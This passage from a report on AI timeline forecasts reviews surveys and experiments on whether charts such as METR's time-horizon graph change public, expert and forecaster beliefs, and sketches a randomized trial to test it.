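| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Among experts who answered both times, the share who chose "technology of the century" as most likely rose from 38% to 53%. But about 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

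The question measures a timeline only indirectly, since someone who expects transformative AI in 2045 could give a low level for 2040. Still, the change in experts' and superforecasters' answers suggests that they came to expect more from AI sooner. METR's chart may have contributed, but the survey can't show how much. The public's answers hardly moved, although the chart reached general news during those nine months. If seeing the chart had a large effect, too few people in the public sample had seen it to change the average noticeably.

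### What the public expected before METR's chart

Long before METR published anything, many Americans expected human-level AI soon. *High-level machine intelligence* reports on a 2018 survey in which the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, asked 2,000 Americans when machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. The median respondent gave a 54% chance by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068.

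The researchers fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve reached a 50% probability in 2026. The same method gave 2061 for the AI researchers whom Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2016. Respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering were only slightly more cautious than everyone else, and their median answer for 2028 was 50%.

Grace's team had used a stricter definition, which required machines to be better than all humans at all tasks. GovAI doubted that this explained so large a gap and cited a July 2017 pilot survey with similar results, in which Americans gave a median chance of 44% by 2027, 62% by 2037 and 83% by 2067. But the pilot asked about computers that perform as well as the average person, which is still much easier than outperforming everyone, so it doesn't show how much the definition mattered.

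The pilot shows that short timelines predate today's well-known charts. It took place ten months before OpenAI published its *AI and Compute* chart and more than seven years before METR published its own, though some respondents may have seen older charts, such as Kurzweil's. So if a large share of the public now expects human-level AI within ten years, we can't assume that viral charts are the cause.

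In the 2026 survey, the public's median date for AI finishing an eight-hour programming task was 2037. That is 11 years later than the 2018 respondents' date for a machine that outperforms the typical person at almost all paid work. The result is odd because such a machine could surely finish the programming task most of the time.

Americans may have become more skeptical, but the wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference. The 2018 survey asked for probabilities at 10, 20 and 50 years, and people who have no idea often answer "fifty-fifty", which shifts the even-odds date toward the earliest year offered. The 2026 survey asked for a date on a measure that most people had probably never thought about. Polls could detect an effect of the charts only if they used the same milestone, question format and type of sample each year.

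For politicians, there is hardly any record of this kind, and the Commission traced von der Leyen's new date to statements by chief executives.

### Why before-and-after comparisons fall short

Suppose a survey had asked the same people for an AGI date in January and March of 2026 and found that the average date had moved two years earlier. Between those months, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, METR published its 12-hour estimate, Matt Shumer's essay drew tens of millions of views, and many programmers began handing their work to agents. The two-year change would reflect the combined effect of all these events, and the survey could not show how much each contributed.

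Comparing people who saw METR's chart with people who didn't wouldn't show whether the chart changed their timelines, since those who saw it probably follow AI more closely. Asking people for their reasons helps, but memory is unreliable. Lifland, a professional AI forecaster, admitted to forgetting the exact reasons for two timeline revisions in 2024. Lifland suspected that the mid-2024 revision came partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines. Members of the public who have never written down a date are unlikely to remember their reasons any better.

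Randomized experiments, which the next section covers, can separate these influences. Outside experiments, the most useful cases are changes METR made to its chart without any change in AI. In January 2026, for example, its larger set of tasks cut the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 from 5.4 months to 4.3.

Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their own doubling times by a similar amount that spring. They listed METR's revision among their reasons, along with newly measured models and further analysis of older data. The revision was large enough to account for most of the change, even if no company had released a new model.

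## What do experiments show about changing people's timeline beliefs?

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether giving people a date for powerful AI changes what they expect or want. They randomly divided 2,440 US adults into four groups. Three groups read a short passage in which experts predicted that AI and robotics could replace workers in jobs from software engineering to nursing. The passage put the arrival of this "transformative AI" in 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The control group got no timeline. Everyone then estimated when their own job and other people's would be automated, and rated their worry about job loss and their support for several policies.

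*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (Menon and Zhang, UC Merced, 2025) found, according to its abstract, that shorter timelines generally didn't increase concern about job loss, nor did they increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining. Taken together, the three groups that had read a timeline were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences were no different.

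UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a news article about the study, reports that only the 2060 passage significantly raised worry on its own. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more credible than a warning of imminent disruption. The difference in significance doesn't show that the 2060 passage worried people more than the 2026 one, because a slightly smaller difference from the control group can miss statistical significance. The study's abstract doesn't support the article's claim that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious.

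The expected dates of job loss are the outcome closest to a timeline belief, but the abstract gives no result for them. According to the university's article, people who read about AI's rapid development predicted automation "somewhat sooner", but shorter timelines did not meaningfully change their views on when job losses would occur. Both findings can be true if the shift was small.

Comparing everyone who read a passage with the control group tests the effect of the whole message, including the claim that experts expect AI to replace workers. Comparing the 2026 group with the 2060 group isolates the effect of the date. Only the first comparison showed a clear effect, so it seems that the prediction worried people a little and that its date hardly mattered.

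The experiment could still have missed a small effect of the date. If the groups were equal in size, each had 610 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations between two groups (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary). The chance is lower for smaller differences.

Menon and Zhang found that even a forecast of human-level AI within a few years didn't make Americans revise their expectations about automation much or demand new policies, so they called these beliefs "stubborn". They also called the public's expectations "remarkably stable", but they surveyed people only once, so their study doesn't show whether these beliefs stay the same from year to year.

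The study is limited evidence of how METR's chart affects readers. Participants were given a conclusion from unnamed experts and could only accept or doubt it. A chart gives readers measurements and lets them draw their own conclusion, which might convince them more. But they might not come away with any date for when AI will replace workers. Menon and Zhang's participants also read one passage once, a year before METR published its chart, whereas people who follow AI see the chart again with each new data point.

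### Expert forecasts and arguments about risk

Other researchers have managed to move beliefs about automation, though sometimes very little. Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Expecting job replacement by GenAI*, studied workers in the United States and Japan. They asked people what share of jobs generative AI would replace, then showed them an expert forecast and asked again. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reports how far the Japanese respondents moved toward the forecast for the coming year:

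new estimate ≈ old estimate + 0.03 × (expert forecast − old estimate)

Someone 20 percentage points below the experts would therefore move up 0.6 points. If timeline beliefs responded as weakly, a person who expected AGI in 2050 and read a forecast of 2030 would move their own forecast about seven months earlier. Beliefs about dates may respond differently, but the example illustrates how small a real effect could be.

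*Beliefs about Bots* (2025) tested employers by giving tax firms information about how far technology could automate the work of tax advisors and auditors. The firms raised their estimates of how automatable those jobs were, and did the same for tax clerks and certified tax assistants, whom the information didn't cover. Readers of METR's chart may likewise extend what it shows about software to other office work, whether or not that inference is sound.

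Information can also calm people. In *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found that most people in their US and German surveys saw digital technology as a major threat to employment. Reading scientific findings about its likely effects reduced these concerns, though how people responded depended on their prior beliefs. A trend chart could likewise move some readers' timelines earlier and others' later, so the average change could be near zero even if individual timelines shifted. Greenblatt's timeline, for example, moved later after GPT-5.

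Tests of arguments about AI risk show that measurements of belief change are noisy. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated the probability again.

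In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their probability (roughly 100 people), 15% lowered it (roughly 75) and 65% kept it the same. The average rose by about 1.3%. If people who changed their answers were equally likely to raise or lower them, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

One of the eleven arguments was a control, which said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, but it was the third worst at raising their probabilities. So people's ratings of a message are a poor guide to whether it changes their beliefs.

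The argument that experts give substantial credence, such as 5%, to human extinction did worst. A commenter suggested that people had moved toward the 5%, which would have lowered many people's estimates because the median starting answer was 11%. A trend chart could similarly lengthen the timeline of someone who already expects AI to advance faster than the chart implies.

Small changes to the polls also affected the results. People changed their answers more often when they used a slider, perhaps because it's hard to hit the same number twice. In the first poll, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their probability while only seven raised it. If charts work similarly, adding METR's caveats could change the direction of the effect as well as its size.

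People with technical training may be harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed people with at least a master's-level understanding of machine learning or a year of relevant work. Participants rated their agreement with statements about AI before and after a short reading, and none of the readings changed their views significantly.

A live event had a larger effect, at least among people who chose to attend. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about his co-written book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, before the audience asked questions.

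About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. The average probability they gave for extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but that exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven wide ranges and the median moved from one range to the next.

After the talk, 29 people chose a higher range, six chose a lower one and 54 didn't change. The share who changed their answers, about 39%, was close to the 35% in AI Impacts' main poll, but here most of the changes were upward. Newcomers were the most likely to change their answers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the topic, nine went up and none went down. Of the ten self-described experts, none went up and two went down.

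However, Kestin and Soares had no control group. Some people may have given higher answers because a speaker had just argued for higher ones, and the half of the audience who didn't complete both surveys may have reacted differently. The study also measured beliefs about risk, and someone can become more afraid of superintelligence without expecting it any sooner.

### Does a chart persuade more than words?

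A 2014 study by Aner Tal and Brian Wansink seemed to show that even a trivial chart makes a claim more believable. They told participants about a new drug that reduced the share of people who caught a cold from 87% to 47%. Some participants also saw a bar chart of the same two numbers. When asked whether the drug really reduced illness, 28 of the 29 people who saw the chart said yes, compared with 21 of the 31 who didn't. Tal and Wansink attributed the difference to charts looking scientific.

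Dragicevic and Jansen (2017), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, suspected instead that the chart helped people see how large the drug's effect was. They repeated the two chart experiments in four studies with 623 people and added a test of understanding. Participants imagined giving the drug to 20 people who would otherwise catch a cold, then estimated how many would still get sick. With the figures above, the right answer was about 11.

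In the table, a ratio below 1 means people with the chart made smaller errors on this test. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Study | People | Chart's effect on belief in the drug | Average error with the chart ÷ error without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | None detected | 0.65 (0.44 to 0.98) |
| 2 | 164 | None detected | 0.91 (0.63 to 1.35) |
| 3 | 176 | None detected | 0.78 (0.55 to 1.08) |
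| 4 | 160 | Lower belief | 0.97 (0.69 to 1.42) |

In the first study, 87% of people with the chart said the drug worked, compared with 90% of those without it. Together, the four studies suggest that the chart slightly improved understanding and, if anything, made people less convinced. Dragicevic and Jansen couldn't explain why their results differed so much from the original. They suggest that in the fourth study, the label "Control" on a bar may have made people more cautious by reminding them that the numbers came from a clinical trial.

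So there is little reason to think that METR's chart persuades people just by looking scientific. But a chart with two bars adds almost nothing to a sentence with the same two numbers, while METR's chart shows a pattern across a couple of dozen models. That pattern is much harder to take in from a paragraph, so the chart could do more to help or mislead readers.

Anshul Vikram Pandey and colleagues (2014) tested whether charts persuade people more than tables do, in an experiment with 720 Americans that Fratamico (2014) summarizes in *The Persuasive Power of Data Visualization*. Participants rated their agreement with a claim about video games and violence, corporate taxes and jobs, or imprisonment and crime. They then read evidence for the claim, with the data in either charts or tables, and rated their agreement again. Charts were about 8% more persuasive than tables for people without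 strong views on the topic.

Tables were more persuasive than charts among people who already disagreed with the claim. Dragicevic and Jansen found a similar pattern in their fourth study: the chart did relatively worse with people who doubted that a company could make such a drug. A chart of AI progress may therefore be least persuasive to skeptics.

Pandey compared charts with tables. A 2020 experiment by Heyer, Raveendranath and Reda, reported in *Pushing the (Visual) Narrative*, compared charts with text, which is closer to "the same facts in words". It used an interactive story about the US opioid epidemic, meant to correct misconceptions about addiction and its treatment. Participants who saw the data as charts changed their attitudes significantly more than those who read it as text.

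Heyer and colleagues also asked some participants to predict the figures before seeing them. These participants were more surprised by the actual figures, but their attitudes changed about as much as everyone else's. Someone's surprise at a new data point on METR's chart may likewise be poor evidence that it changed their mind.

On the whole, charts can persuade more than words or tables when they show a real pattern and the reader has no firm opinion. But none of these experiments asked people to forecast a date, and expectations about AI may not respond to charts the way attitudes toward addiction or taxes do.

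### Trials that come close

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to see a chart of AI progress and then measured their timeline beliefs. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed people about METR's time horizon but did not assign some of them to see the chart.

*Anticipating AI* (Fossett, 2026), a registered trial led from Johns Hopkins University, might be relevant. It studies beliefs about technological progress and decisions about learning. The trial started in July 2025 and was due to end on September 30, 2026, but no results appear to be public. The researchers withheld the design and outcomes to keep them from participants, so it is unclear whether the trial includes a chart.

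Other recent trials give people information about AI and work. In *AI Survey France*, a randomly chosen group sees an infographic about AI's impact on their own occupation, which is one of about 400 categories. The control group gets no such information, so the trial can't separate the effect of the picture from the effect of the facts in it. Cullen (2026) registered a trial, *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Career Choice*, that gives people information about AI and the labor market, then measures their beliefs about AI and their career preferences.

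Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, planned to show 1,500 people one of three short videos. One explains how technology can replace workers, another explains how it can make them more productive, and the third, for the control group, explains an unrelated idea in economics. The trial doesn't include a progress chart, but its design would work well for testing one.

### What a direct test would look like

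A direct test could show people METR data in one of three forms: a chart with a log axis, a chart with a linear axis, or a paragraph of text. Half the people in each group would also get an extrapolation, either as a trendline drawn to 2030 or as a sentence with the values it implies. Half of all participants would get data from 2019 onward and the rest from 2023 onward, which makes 12 versions (3 × 2 × 2). A control group would see a chart unrelated to timelines, such as one showing the amount of AI-generated music.

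Every version of the chart would need the same title and neutral wording. Georgia Tech describes research by Chase Stokes, Cindy Xiong and Marti Hearst, who found that people often reach the conclusion that a chart's title and annotations suggest. If only one version said that AI was "accelerating", the experiment would partly test the effect of that word.

Participants would then estimate when AI will be able to complete a year-long software task with a 50% success rate and when AGI, under a stated definition, will arrive. A chart might shift the first date, which people can read directly off the trend, but not the second. The survey should also ask for the probability of each milestone by fixed years, so that people who think AGI will never come can answer.

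An experiment comparing versions of a trend chart would also need to test understanding, for example by asking what the hours on the axis measure. Researchers could then compare how much each version changed understanding and beliefs, as Dragicevic and Jansen did. If a version changed beliefs a lot without improving understanding, people were probably persuaded by its appearance.

The required size depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. For a comparison between two equal groups, the usual formula is

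n = 2 × (2.8 / d)²

where n is the number of people in each group and d is the true difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance. The table applies the formula to four groups of equal size: log chart, linear chart, text and control. To express the effect in years, it assumes that people's AGI dates have a standard deviation of 20 years, an invented figure.

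| True difference | In years | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 standard deviations | 4 years | 392 | 1,568 |
| 0.1 standard deviations | 2 years | 1,568 | 6,272 |
| 0.03 standard deviations | About 7 months | 17,422 | 69,688 |

A trial about the size of Bottan and Preuss's could detect a four-year shift but would often miss a two-year shift. If people responded to METR's chart as weakly as Japanese workers responded to expert forecasts, even 6,000 participants would be far too few. Testing whether a trendline has a larger effect on a log axis than on a linear one would take about four times as many people as testing the trendline's overall effect, if the difference between the axes were as large as that overall effect.

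The effect of the choice of data window is even harder to test by asking people when they expect AGI. Even a reader who fully believed METR's trend line would expect AI to complete year-long tasks only about one year sooner if shown the trend since 2023 instead of the trend since 2019. People's AGI dates vary by decades, so a difference that small would be very hard to detect. Their dates for the software milestone should vary less, at least among people who have just seen the data, so researchers would have a better chance of detecting the effect by asking about that milestone.

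The researchers would ask the same questions again several weeks later, without showing the chart. Menon and Zhang, AI Impacts, and Kestin and Soares all measured beliefs right after the message, when people may repeat a number they have just seen. If a third of the participants didn't return, the trial would have to start with about 9,400 people to keep 6,272. New models would probably come out during those weeks, but with random assignment the news would reach all the groups, so any remaining difference would still come from what they saw on the first day.

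Even this trial wouldn't fully reproduce how people see the charts on social media. Participants would be paid to study a chart for a minute, whereas people scrolling through a feed may pass it quickly, and a repost usually comes with a comment from someone they follow. Researchers could add such comments as another condition. They would also need separate samples of policymakers and professional forecasters, whose reactions may differ from the public's. Both groups are too small for a trial with thousands of people, so a study of them could probably compare only two versions, such as the log chart and the paragraph of text.
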